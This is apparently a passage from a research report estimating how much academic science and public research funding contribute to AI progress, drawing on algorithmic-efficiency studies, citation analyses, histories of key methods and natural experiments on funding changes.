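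Gundlach and colleagues then tested whether the gains depend on scale. Before 2017, many language models used a design called the LSTM, which reads text one word at a time. It has since been replaced by the Transformer, which can process a whole passage in parallel. They trained both designs at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They estimate that the Transformer was about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM at 2017 compute budgets, and that even an early type of Transformer would have been about 350 times as efficient at 2023 budgets.

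Correcting the balance between model size and training data also helps more as budgets grow, and it contributed another 3.7-fold gain. Everything else in the reconstruction contributed 2.6-fold. Together the gains multiply to about 3,360-fold, and the two changes that help more at larger budgets account for 88 percent of that on a logarithmic scale.

This makes it hard to separate scaling from ideas. Most of the Transformer's benefit in 2023 came from an idea published six years earlier, but much of that benefit would not have appeared without larger compute budgets. Compute and the idea produced that part jointly, so it can't be divided between them. The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger models that all use the same modern design. The models' efficiency grows by 63 percent a year relative to the LSTM but stays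 at twice that of an ordinary Transformer. A researcher who used the LSTM as the baseline would therefore record rapid algorithmic progress even in years without new ideas.

The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. The LSTM experiments all used fewer than 10^17 arithmetic operations, but the conclusion is about models that used 10^22 or more. The LSTM might also have scaled better with more tuning, since few people have studied how to scale it up. Epoch AI adds that models improved a good deal in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute. Better data and post-training explain that improvement more easily than the growing value of old ideas at larger scale.

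### DeepSeek and the cost of experiments

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest article for Epoch AI, Josephson (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a literature review and some small experiments. Josephson's team calls an innovation compute-independent if it already helps small models and compute-dependent if it helps only large ones. Three compute-independent changes together made a small version of GPT-2 about 3.5 times as efficient. The Transformer, which the team classes as compute-dependent, gave gains of 10- to 50-fold at large scale. Josephson guesses that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99 percent of the cumulative gain, though the estimate is based partly on which innovations appear only in the largest published models.

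DeepSeek, a Chinese company, is the best-known example of a developer using better ideas to train a model with less compute. Export controls limited its access to advanced chips, yet the final training run of its DeepSeek-V3 took only 2.8 million hours of processor time. Meta used 30.8 million hours, on more powerful chips, for the largest Llama 3.1 model. DeepSeek still needed a lot of compute to benefit from its ideas because, as Josephson points out, the methods that helped it most work best in large models. One of them, mixture of experts, activates only part of a very large model for each piece of text. A laboratory with a hundredth of DeepSeek's budget would have gained much less from the same ideas.

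The comparison with Llama may also overstate DeepSeek's efficiency. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek, across all its models in their data, used compute only 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, while Microsoft used it about 60 times as efficiently.

Finding such methods also takes compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into the final training of models it released, and the rest into experiments and other training runs. Chinese companies seem to have split their compute similarly. Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

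An idea can also have little use until models get larger. In 2019, researchers introduced multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, and tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a problem. It became valuable once models grew, though it still did not make training more efficient. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, it performed slightly worse than the original method on texts of the same length but made much longer texts practical.

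Researchers don't yet know how tightly compute limits discovery. Tom Davidson, one of the economists who modelled AI research as a network of sectors, has argued that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. He also argues that algorithmic progress did not slow when training runs became so expensive that few organisations could afford the largest. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, far more than most outsiders can use. Cunningham and colleagues report that the one attempt to measure whether more researchers can make up for less experimental compute was inconclusive.

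This affects outside researchers' ability to test ideas more than their ability to come up with them. A university group can propose a method that will be valuable in a very large model, but it may be unable to show this, and a company then has to use its own compute to find out. More papers would speed up AI less if companies already have more promising ideas than they can test.

### Spending and cheaper chips

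Training compute grows mainly because companies spend more. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that since 2023 the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year, after inflation. If compute for the largest models grows fivefold a year, spending must grow about 3.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale, better price-performance accounts for a quarter of the growth in compute and spending for three-quarters. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) assumes that hardware improves 1.5-fold a year and investment grows 2.5-fold, which raises the hardware share to about 31 percent.

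Company accounts are consistent with this. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its recent findings, spending on compute grows about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These totals include compute used to serve customers, so they are only a rough guide to training budgets.

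Scientific research can directly improve the price-performance of chips. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* compares Nvidia's 2016 P100 chip with its recent GB300. The newer chip costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation and does about 200 times as much work, so a dollar buys roughly 37 times the performance. But price-performance can also improve without new science. Most of the money spent on AI chips goes to Nvidia, which earns high margins, and some chips from other designers, such as Google, offer more performance per dollar. Measured price-performance would rise if Nvidia cut its margins or buyers switched to those chips.

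### What the measured rates imply for the science effect

None of these data sets records where a method came from. Assuming that science does not drive spending, the studies can therefore set an upper limit on the effect of science on AI progress, but they can't show how far below that limit the actual effect is.

The table below recalculates the 55-day example with compute growing fivefold a year and price-performance growing 49 percent a year. In the first two columns of results, outside science supplies half of the hardware gain. It also supplies part of the growth in algorithmic efficiency, which is a fifth of the total in the first column and a fixed 25 percent a year in the second. The last column shows the upper limit.

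| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Source with about this rate | Science supplies a fifth of it | Science supplies a fixed amount | Science supplies all gains in chips, methods and data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Patel and Han | 51 days | 74 days | 152 days |
| 3-fold | *From AGI to ASI* | 56 days | 56 days | 202 days |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 60 days | 45 days | 235 days |
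| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 62 days | 39 days | 252 days |
| 60-fold | MIRI | 65 days | 27 days | 288 days |

The upper limit rises from about five months to more than nine as the measured rate of progress increases. The effect hardly changes if science always supplies a fifth of the gain, because faster progress increases both what science adds and what companies would have achieved anyway. If science instead supplies a fixed amount, a higher measured rate makes the effect smaller. Epoch AI prefers the tenfold rate to the threefold one mainly because of post-training. If companies developed most of that themselves, the fixed amount is the better assumption, and the effect is nearer 39 days than 62.

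The upper limit is lower if the gains from some ideas depend on how much compute is used. Suppose efficiency triples each year, but half of that growth, measured in logarithms, comes from running old methods with more compute. Better chips then explain more of the progress, and new methods explain less. The effect falls only from 56 to 51 days, but the upper limit falls from 202 to 146 days.

If science's share of the algorithmic gain stays at a fifth, varying growth from 1.6-fold to 60-fold changes the effect by only two weeks. Raising that share by ten percentage points at threefold growth also changes the effect by about two weeks.

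## Tracing AI methods back to their scientific sources

To find out how much of this progress came from outside science, researchers start from an important AI system and work backwards. They follow its references to earlier papers, look up which institutions those papers came from, and sometimes do the same with patents. This shows where people first published a method, but it is harder to determine whether AI would have advanced more slowly without that publication.

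### Citations, affiliations and patents

Many citations show only that an author knew of the cited work. In *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to sort 1.4 million citations of AI models in scientific papers by whether the scientists had used the model or only mentioned it. Counting every citation as use overstated actual use by 160 percent over five years. AI papers probably also cite some earlier science without using it.

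Affiliations are ambiguous because many papers have authors from both universities and companies. Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* (2026) counts a system as a collaboration if at least 30 percent of its authors come from each side, so a system with one academic among five authors does not count.

In *Who is leading in AI?*, Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) traced each innovation used in the ten largest documented language models of the time to the earliest paper on it, and credited the companies involved. The models used Google's innovations most often, and OpenAI's about a third as often. They credited Google with layer normalisation, for example, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a workable range. The three researchers who introduced it all worked at the University of Toronto, and only Geoffrey Hinton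 also worked at Google.

Researchers who study patents must first decide which ones concern AI. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2022) compared four ways of identifying AI patents among those granted in the United States from 1990 to 2019. One method used keywords, another used citations of AI research, and two came from patent authorities. The smallest set contained about 67,000 patents and the largest about 595,000, and all four methods agreed on only 1.36 percent of the patents. Growth in AI patents had recently sped up according to two methods and slowed down according to the other two. Selecting AI patents by their citations of research also risks circular reasoning, because the selected patents will necessarily cite research.

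### Universities and companies

In *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) sorted AI conference papers from 1995 to 2020 by whether the authors came from universities, companies or both. Their largest analysis covers about 205,000 papers. They called a paper highly cited if its citations over five years put it in the top 10 percent for its year. Among papers from 2015, those written only by company researchers were about 74 percent more likely to be highly cited than those written only by academics. Adjusting for team size, seniority and subfield shrinks the average gap in citations by about 30 percent.

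Liang and colleagues also examined 173 notable language and vision models. Around 2012, universities still produced most of those with state-of-the-art results. In 2022, company teams produced 25 and academic teams produced 2.

Academic papers scored higher than company papers on novelty, which Liang and colleagues measured by how rarely other papers cite the same combinations of journals and conferences. In 2020, the median score of academic papers was 2.8 times that of company papers. But the measure does not distinguish between bringing ideas into AI and applying AI to other fields. One of their examples of highly novel work applies neural networks and Bayesian statistics to chest X-rays, which may help radiologists without giving AI companies anything to use.

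These figures cover the period up to 2022. According to *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025), companies led early publishing on large language models, but by 2024 universities such as Tsinghua and Nanyang Technological University had overtaken many of them in number of papers.

This may partly mean that companies publish less. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) found that the share of industry-funded papers at leading AI conferences rose to 11 percent in 2020 and fell to 9 percent in 2022. They suggest that companies had begun to release results through their own channels.

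Companies still read academic work. In language research, more than half of the citations in company papers went to academic papers in every period up to 2022, according to *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research*. That share grew until 2012 and has fallen since 2017, when Google published the Transformer.

MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) is about the opposite flow, from AI into science. In the underlying study, Trišović and colleagues found that scientists mostly use small and old models. In 2024, the average new model was 6.9 times as large as the average model that scientists used. This doesn't directly measure what AI companies take from universities, but it suggests that few academics work with models large enough to show which ideas work only at scale.

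### The methods inside two leading models

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, gives the most direct evidence on the share that comes from universities. He catalogued 36 innovations used in pretraining, the main stage of training, for Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He attributes 29 of them to companies and these seven to universities:

| Method | What it does | First published | Age when the model's report came out |
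|---|---|---|---|
| Warp specialisation | Divides work among groups of threads on a graphics chip | 2014 | 10.9 years |
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits words into common fragments | 2015 | 8.9 years |
| AdamW | Adjusts a network's weights during training | 2017 | 6.7 years |
| RMSNorm | Keeps numbers inside the network in a workable range | 2019 | 4.8 years |
| FlashAttention | Reduces slow memory transfers | 2022 | 2.2 years |
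| Context parallelism | Spreads long texts over many chips | 2023 | 0.8 years |
| Annealing on high-quality data | Saves the best data for the end of training | 2024 | 0.2 years |

Seven out of 36 is 19 percent, close to the fifth of algorithmic progress that the 55-day example attributes to outside science. But a count gives a minor trick the same weight as the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer and a better balance between model size and data account for 88 percent of the gain in efficiency, and Barnett attributes both to companies. By these figures, universities supplied at most 12 percent of the algorithmic gain. Using 12 percent in the example would leave the 24 days that come from better hardware unchanged and shrink the other 31 to about 18, for a total of about 42 days.

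The catalogue may also give universities too little credit. Barnett assigns each innovation to one sector and leaves out the earlier research it builds on. He counts a method for running models with 8-bit numbers as industrial, although its first author, Tim Dettmers, was a doctoral student at the University of Washington. The Transformer came from Google, but it relies on attention, which lets a model give more weight to the relevant parts of a text. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio, all at universities, had introduced attention for machine translation in 2014. Nobody can say what fraction of the Transformer's gain is due to their work. Barnett also warns that developers tend to cite their own work. Of the 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3, 5 came from DeepSeek.

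The median university method was almost five years old when the model's report came out, while the median company method was a little over two. Seven methods are too few to draw a firm conclusion from this difference, and earlier models had already used several of them.

About half of the 36 innovations needed no more hardware than eight Nvidia H100 chips, which is within reach of many university groups. But the amount of hardware used to develop new methods has roughly doubled each year. Barnett calculates that if this continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s.

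A method's origin doesn't show whether it improved the model. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Of the 73 claims to a new architecture or training method in these reports, only 19 came with a controlled comparison with and without the change. Türkoğlu also cites experiments in which most proposed changes to the Transformer brought no improvement when researchers tested them in a shared codebase.

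New models also reuse many older design elements. Of 48 architectures added in 2025 to a widely used code library, 39 took at least two of their three core blocks from another model, though this partly reflects how the library's programmers write code. Apart from an optional setting, the attention code of Alibaba's Qwen3 differs from Llama's in four lines, two added and two changed. Those lines add a normalisation step that other researchers had published in 2023. Türkoğlu points out that such a small change can still matter a lot in training.

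### How much AI draws on other fields

An across-the-board policy speeds up physics and psychology as well as computer science, so its effect on AI depends partly on which fields AI researchers use. *We are Who We Cite* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2023) examined about 77,000 papers on natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with text and speech. Computer science received about 54 percent of the citations made by these papers in 1990 and 83 percent in 2020. Over the whole period, linguistics received 7.6 percent, mathematics 2.8 percent and psychology 2.6 percent.

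Wahle and colleagues also calculated an index of diversity:

diversity = 1 − the sum of the squared shares of all fields

The chance that two randomly chosen citations go to different fields fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022. The growing share of citations to computer science explains nearly all of the fall, since its 2022 share of 0.83 alone gives 1 − 0.83² = 0.31.

Among citations to fields outside computer science, the share going to linguistics fell from 60 to 27 percent between 2000 and 2020, while the share going to mathematics grew. Language models improved greatly in those years, and faster progress in linguistics would probably have done little to speed up that improvement.

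Other parts of AI may have developed differently. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024 and concluded that AI's reliance on other disciplines had grown. Language processing might be unusual because it began partly as a branch of linguistics. Gnewuch and Ruas found that papers with industry funding cite a slightly narrower range of fields than others. The ten fields these papers cite most receive 77 percent of their citations, compared with 72 percent for papers without funding.

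Citation counts are bad at detecting old influences, because once computer scientists adopt an idea from physics, later authors cite the computer scientists. In Gnewuch and Ruas's data, the average cited paper is about five years old. A low share of citations to physics is therefore compatible with the view in MIT News' *On the future of AI and the mathematical and physical sciences* (2026) that decades of research in mathematics and physics fuelled today's AI. To test that view, we have to trace individual methods much further back.

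### Backpropagation

Developers train almost every neural network with backpropagation. A network contains many adjustable weights, and training changes each one in the direction that reduces the network's errors. Testing the weights one at a time would take at least one run of the network for each weight. Backpropagation works backwards from the error through the layers and calculates the right direction for every weight, using about as much computation as a few runs.

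The mathematics of backpropagation came from outside AI. Engineers studying flight paths worked out a version of it around 1960. Seppo Linnainmaa, a student at the University of Helsinki, described the general method in 1970 in a thesis on rounding errors in computer arithmetic. Paul Werbos derived it again in his 1974 Harvard doctoral thesis on prediction in the social sciences, and later proposed it for neural networks. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in 1986. Liang and colleagues credit these three with formally introducing it, but tracing citations back only to them leaves out the earlier work.

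The method had some early commercial success, for example in reading handwritten cheques in the 1990s, but it became dominant only after 2012. That year three researchers at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. They trained their network on 1.2 million labelled photographs from ImageNet, a dataset built by academics, using two graphics cards made for video games. The win came 26 years after the famous paper and 42 years after Linnainmaa's thesis. Cheap parallel chips, a large dataset and better techniques for training networks with many layers made it possible.

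### Diffusion models

Many image and video generators use diffusion models. During training, the developer adds random noise to pictures step by step until nothing recognisable remains, and a network learns to remove a small amount of the noise at a time. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes it gradually.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Stanford and Berkeley proposed diffusion models in 2015. They borrowed the idea from non-equilibrium thermodynamics, the physics of systems that have not settled down, such as a drop of ink spreading through water. Their images were not good enough to attract much attention. In 2020, Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel at Berkeley simplified the training and used a better network, and their results matched those of leading image generators. Popular products followed in 2022, including Stable Diffusion, which grew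 out of work at a university in Munich, and OpenAI's DALL-E 2.

The delay from the first paper to wide use was therefore about seven years, much shorter than for backpropagation. By 2015, researchers already had fast chips, large collections of pictures and good software for neural networks. They mainly lacked a better version of the method, which academics supplied. But if we count from the physics, the delay is several decades.

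Diffusion is a clear case of physics speeding up AI, but mostly in pictures, video and sound. It has contributed less to the AI capabilities that worry people most. Leading language models generally do not use diffusion and instead produce text one fragment at a time.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. The idea comes partly from psychology. In the 1890s, Edward Thorndike put cats in boxes they could open from inside and found that the cats gradually came to repeat the actions that had let them out. Reinforcement learning also draws on control theory, where Richard Bellman developed methods in the 1950s for choosing a series of actions with the best total result.

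Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton brought the two together at the University of Massachusetts from the late 1970s. One difficulty is that rewards often come late. A chess program, for example, learns whether it won only after dozens of moves. In temporal-difference learning, which Sutton set out in full in 1988 at the telecoms company GTE, the program learns from changes in its own predictions. If one position looks good but the next looks bad, the program lowers its rating of the first without waiting for the game to end.

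Reinforcement learning worked early in a few games. In 1992, an IBM backgammon program played nearly as well as the best humans. Reinforcement learning took about another thirty years to matter for general-purpose AI. In 2022, OpenAI used it to train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and from 2024 companies used it to teach models to reason at length. The algorithms derive from a family that Ronald Williams, who co-wrote the 1986 backpropagation paper, described in 1992.

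A good starting point had been missing. A program that never finds a right answer gets no reward to learn from, but a language model trained on large amounts of text is right often enough to improve. That training depended on the companies' computing power.

### Would someone else have found the method?

Neural network researchers would have had backpropagation even if Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams had never published, because David Parker and Yann LeCun had each described similar methods in 1985. Diffusion models also had a second origin. In 2019, Yang Song and Stefano Ermon at Stanford reached almost the same technique from a method that the statistician Aapo Hyvärinen had published in 2005. Without the thermodynamics paper, good diffusion models might have come a year or two later, or hardly later at all. Similarly, Ian Witten had published a form of temporal-difference learning in 1977.

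A method comes into wide use once somebody has discovered it and the other ingredients, such as hardware, are ready. A discovery therefore speeds up wide use only if nobody else would have found the method by the time those ingredients were ready. For example, if a method is discovered in 1990 but its hardware isn't ready until 2012, and somebody else would have discovered it in 2000, the first discovery doesn't bring wide use forward at all. If the second discovery would have come in 2015, the first brings wide use forward by three years.

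By this reasoning, the 1986 paper had little effect on when backpropagation took over, but this leaves out what people learned before then. Between 1986 and 2012, a small group of researchers improved neural networks and trained students, which they could not have done without backpropagation. The 2012 breakthrough drew on their experience as well as on the chips.

Multiple discovery is also better evidence about the effect of a single paper than about the effect of science as a whole. The people who independently discovered backpropagation all relied on the same mathematics and computers, and most worked at universities. If all of science had moved more slowly, the second and third discoverers would have been late too. A funder whose policy affects all of science therefore can't assume that someone else would have made the discoveries on time. The stronger reason to expect a small effect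 is that AI methods have to wait for other ingredients, and faster science shortens that wait only if it also brings cheaper chips or more data.

Informal influence is a reason to expect research to have a larger effect than citations imply. Two of the three researchers behind the 2012 result, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, were Hinton's doctoral students. Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI, and citations don't capture what he learned in Toronto. Liang and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their data and note that most industry researchers trained at universities. The share of new AI doctoral graduates who took jobs in industry rose from 41 percent in 2011 to 71 percent in 2022, according to figures in *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity*. Universities could therefore contribute more through their graduates even as their papers become less important.

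### The stock and the pace of science

Good methods can go unused for decades, so others may be going unused now. Some people who follow AI research argue that published computer science and neuroscience are full of ideas that nobody has tested properly. They think researchers could find many useful methods by trying old ideas on modern hardware, even if most attempts failed. If they are right, the science already published matters more to AI than how much scientists add each year.

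In a hypothetical example, AI companies know of 1,000 untested ideas, one in fifty of which works, and have enough compute to test 100 a year. They find two useful methods a year. If universities publish another 100 ideas of the same quality, the companies still find two a year, and the backlog of untested ideas grows. Faster science helps only if the new ideas are better than those in the backlog or help companies choose what to test.

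The three histories above support the idea of a large stock, but they are a biased sample, because people write histories of methods that succeeded. Türkoğlu cites tests in which most changes to the Transformer did not help. These results suggest that a typical published idea is worth little to an AI company, and finding the valuable ones takes compute.

Citation patterns suggest that recent science matters more than old science. Gnewuch and Ruas found that AI papers most often cite work from two years earlier, and that industry-funded papers cite slightly newer work than others. AI researchers may already have absorbed what was useful in older papers, leaving mainly new results to add something. Or they may have stopped looking, in which case the old papers still contain unused ideas. Gnewuch and Ruas lean towards the second explanation, warning that forgetting older work can lead to needless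 reinvention.

The two readings give quite different values for an extra year of science. If scientific output grows by 5 percent a year and companies can draw on everything ever published, an extra year's output adds about 5 percent to what they can use. If they use only the last five years of papers, it adds more than 20 percent, though only until the extra papers are more than five years old.

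AI systems that read papers and run experiments could change which interpretation applies. They can search old literature far more easily than people can, which would at first make existing research more valuable and new papers less so. If they worked through most of the existing research, AI companies would again depend on the pace of new research, including research done by AI systems.

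## What happened when research funding or staffing changed

Funders favour fields that already look promising, and those fields might have done well anyway, so comparing well-funded fields with poorly funded ones doesn't reliably show the effect of funding. Economists therefore look for natural experiments, in which funding or staffing changes for reasons unrelated to the promise of the research. If two groups of researchers were progressing similarly before the change and then diverge, the change is the most likely cause.

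Several strong studies of funding or staffing changes cover public research money in general, and a few cover academics who work on AI. No published study appears to measure the effect on AI capability, so applying these results to AI means assuming some of the steps between a change in funding or staffing and AI progress.

### Health grants and company patents

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, tested whether research areas that received extra money from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) by luck led to more patents at drug and biotechnology companies. Committees of scientists rank the grant applications in each scientific area. Each NIH institute, which usually covers one group of diseases, then funds its applications in order of rank until its budget runs out. Applications just above and just below the cutoff are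 of similar quality, so which ones get funded is partly luck, and some areas receive more than their expected share. Azoulay and colleagues calculated this extra money from the 25 applications on each side of every cutoff.

An extra $10 million in NIH funding for a research area led to 2.7 more company patents, or about one for every two or three grants. Azoulay and colleagues also counted related patents that don't cite NIH-funded work, so the estimate accounts for companies cutting their own research when the government does more. Half of the resulting patents concerned diseases outside the funding institute's remit, so a study that looks for benefits only in the funded field can miss many of them.

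Grant holders' own patents made up only a small part of the effect. Companies seem to have gained mainly from published research, which AI companies can read too. But the delays were long. Only 20 percent of grants from the early 1980s had contributed to a patent within ten years, though grants from the early 1990s were on track to reach almost 40 percent. Even after twenty years, fewer than 5 percent of grants had produced research cited in a patent on an approved drug.

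### Government research and productivity

Clancy points out in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that the results of one programme may not hold for public research as a whole. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, studied the entire US economy. They identified 257 large changes in the research budgets of five federal agencies between 1947 and 2019, and read budget documents, speeches and newspapers to find out why each one happened. They excluded 46 changes that responded to short-term economic conditions, such as increases in stimulus packages. Most of the others had long-term aims, such as putting a man on the moon or reducing deaths from cancer.

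Fieldhouse and Mertens mainly measured business productivity, meaning output that growth in labour and capital does not explain. When non-defence research budgets rose enough to enlarge the government's accumulated stock of research by 1 percent, productivity eventually rose by about 0.2 percent. It did not change noticeably for several years, and the increase became clear only after 8 to 15 years. Part of the increase came from new schools, roads and other infrastructure that states and cities built after the budgets rose. Without that infrastructure, the increase was about 0.11 percent. They estimate that non-defence research returned 140 to 210 percent a year and accounted for at least a fifth of post-war productivity growth.

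Studying the whole US economy captures spillovers between fields, but it leaves no comparison group. Fieldhouse and Mertens therefore had to use earlier trends, stock prices and other data to predict how productivity would have changed without the funding changes. Most of the extra non-defence money went to NASA, followed by the NIH, so the estimate is weak evidence about computer science.

Fieldhouse and Mertens found no clear effect from defence research, but the funding increases they studied mostly paid for product development, much of it at companies. *Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026) shows that cuts to defence funding for university research did have an effect. In 1970 the Department of Defense was the most important funder of university research in the physical sciences and engineering. Political pressure then reduced that funding by nearly two-thirds within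 a few years. Universities ended up with fewer scientists, trained fewer PhDs and produced less research, and innovation that drew on science appears to have declined in related technologies. The kind of research probably matters more than which department pays for it. The physical sciences are also closer to chipmaking than medicine is, which makes the 1970s cuts more relevant to AI than the NIH results.

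### What researchers do after a cut

*Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023) followed about 18,000 people who worked on research grants at 22 US universities between 2001 and 2017. It compared researchers in narrow fields where federal funding suddenly fell by at least 40 percent with others in the same university department whose fields had avoided such cuts.

Researchers published about 15 percent fewer papers after a funding cut, and the missing papers tended to be the more basic and more cited kind. Their chance of founding a high-tech company fell by an amount equal to about 80 percent of the average chance. Their chance of being named on a patent roughly doubled, but the extra patents were of lower quality. Companies replaced some of the lost money and often ended up owning the results. In fields with any private funding, that funding rose by 29 percent, and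 researchers' total funding fell by only 14 percent.

Babina and colleagues mention a computing example in their introduction. In 2004 the US government cut university computer science funding at DARPA, a military research agency, from $214 million to $123 million, partly because companies were paying for more university research. Babina and colleagues did not estimate the cut's effect separately. They also counted papers in PubMed, a biomedical database that leaves out most computer science, so the 15 percent figure may not apply to AI research.

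Private money could weaken the link between public funding and AI progress, or temporarily reverse it. If a university group loses a grant and an AI company pays for its next project, the group may publish less but do work more useful to that company. Similarly, the 1970s cuts made early-career scientists with defence funding more likely than their peers to leave universities, and many went into industry.

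### AI professors who left universities

*Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (Gofman and Jin, 2022) provides the most direct evidence on AI academics. Gofman and Jin counted 211 full or partial departures of AI professors from North American universities between 2004 and 2018, 149 for jobs in industry and 62 to found companies. They then looked at 504 graduates who had founded AI companies, to see whether a university produced fewer founders after its professors left.

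A typical increase in departures of tenured professors (one standard deviation) led to nearly 5 percent fewer AI founders among students who graduated four to six years later. These students' companies also raised about 20 percent less early funding. Departures in the three years before graduation had no significant effect, probably because those students had already learned from the professors. The losses were largest when the departing professors worked on deep learning, the branch of AI that uses neural networks with many layers.

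The pattern is unlikely to reflect professors leaving universities that were already declining, because Gofman and Jin found no similar drop in other software and internet companies founded by graduates. On average, the founders in their data started companies more than two years after graduating and raised outside money a year after that. With these delays, a professor's departure affected funding about seven to nine years later.

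These results show that universities pass on knowledge that people can't easily get from free courses and open-source code, but not that AI progress slowed when professors left. Google hired Geoffrey Hinton and Facebook hired Yann LeCun, and a count of student startups doesn't include the AI work they and their teams did there. Losing a teacher probably slows AI progress years later, while giving a researcher access to large computers may speed it up immediately. To find the net effect, we would have to measure both.

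*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), a review of research on innovation, summarises a much larger analysis by Jurowetzki and colleagues, which covered 143,000 AI researchers and 1.7 million papers. They found that academics who moved to industry later published papers that were less cited and less novel. But companies keep some of their best results secret, and the people who moved may have differed from those who stayed. The finding is consistent with a loss to public science, but also with faster progress in AI.

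### Access to computing power

Many academic AI researchers have little computing power. In a 2024 survey cited in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), a typical researcher could use about four graphics processors (GPUs) at a time, and 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing. If this shortage holds back useful ideas, giving academics more chips should speed up AI progress.

So far researchers have mainly studied correlations. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) examines papers on large general-purpose models. The median accepted paper used four GPUs, but the mean was 46 because a few projects used far more. Institutions with more computing power generally published more, especially in industry, but some highly cited papers came from institutions with little. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026)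 bases the conclusion in its title on papers from leading language processing conferences. We can't infer from either result how a hundred extra GPUs would affect a given team, because successful teams also find it easier to get GPUs.

Another study treats the unexpected success of deep learning in 2012 as a shock to the field. According to the abstract, quoted by Marginal Revolution in *Is AI centralizing research influence?* (2020), large companies and elite universities then took a growing share of major AI conferences and crowded out lower-ranked universities. The abstract reports causal evidence about who publishes, but none about how fast AI improves.

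The US export controls that limited DeepSeek's access to advanced chips are closer to a test whose outcome is AI capability. They tightened sharply in October 2022, and *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how the company made do with H800 chips, which complied with earlier US rules. But the controls affected both companies and universities, so they can't show the separate effect of research outside companies. The US government also acted because it expected Chinese AI to advance, so its choice of target wasn't random.

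### The US science cuts of 2025 and 2026

Recent cuts in US science funding are large enough to show up in many fields. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of basic research outside medicine, had cancelled or suspended 1,996 grants by January 2026. *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少* (Wen Lele, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on reporting in *Nature*, forecast only about 6,100 new NSF grants for the fiscal year that ended in September, 46 percent below the average for 2021 to 2024 and the fewest since the early 1980s. In computer science, the NSF had made 474 awards so far that year, against an average of 838, according to the title of Granted's *NSF's Biggest AI Funding Door Closes September 10* (2026), a post on a commercial website about grants. Major research universities also admitted 15 percent fewer PhD students in autumn 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Wall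 Street Journal (2026).

Grant counts exaggerate how much money universities lost. In April, APS News' *Science Policy News from AIP* (2026) reported that the NIH had made about 10,000 awards so far that fiscal year, compared with around 18,000 by the same point in earlier years. Yet AAMC's *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026) shows that the NIH committed its full budget by the end of the year. NSF has begun paying for most grants in full at the start, which leaves less money for new ones even if total spending stays the same. But NSF did fall more than a billion dollars behind on grants, according to *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn, 2026). Wen's article reported that the government had moved about $1 billion of NSF's $8.8 billion budget into a central account, and an NSF employee said most of it was for a programme that supports fields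 such as advanced materials and AI.

The cuts are a poor natural experiment for AI. If the government protects AI because it looks promising, comparing AI with other fields will overstate the effect of funding, because some of the progress would have happened anyway. It would be better to compare AI topics that lost grants for procedural reasons with similar topics that didn't. Court orders and settlements also complicate the analysis, because they helped restore about 4,550 of the nearly 5,800 NIH grants that the government had terminated, frozen or disrupted.

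*Science under Threat?* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) uses the political pressure of 2025 as a natural experiment to study economists. US agencies had begun screening grants for words such as "diversity" and "climate crisis". Economists at universities that depended more on federal money became 2.5 percentage points less likely than others to write papers that used such words about gender, race or the environment. They did not publish less than economists at other US universities. Economists need little equipment, so a machine learning group that can't pay for students or computers may respond differently.

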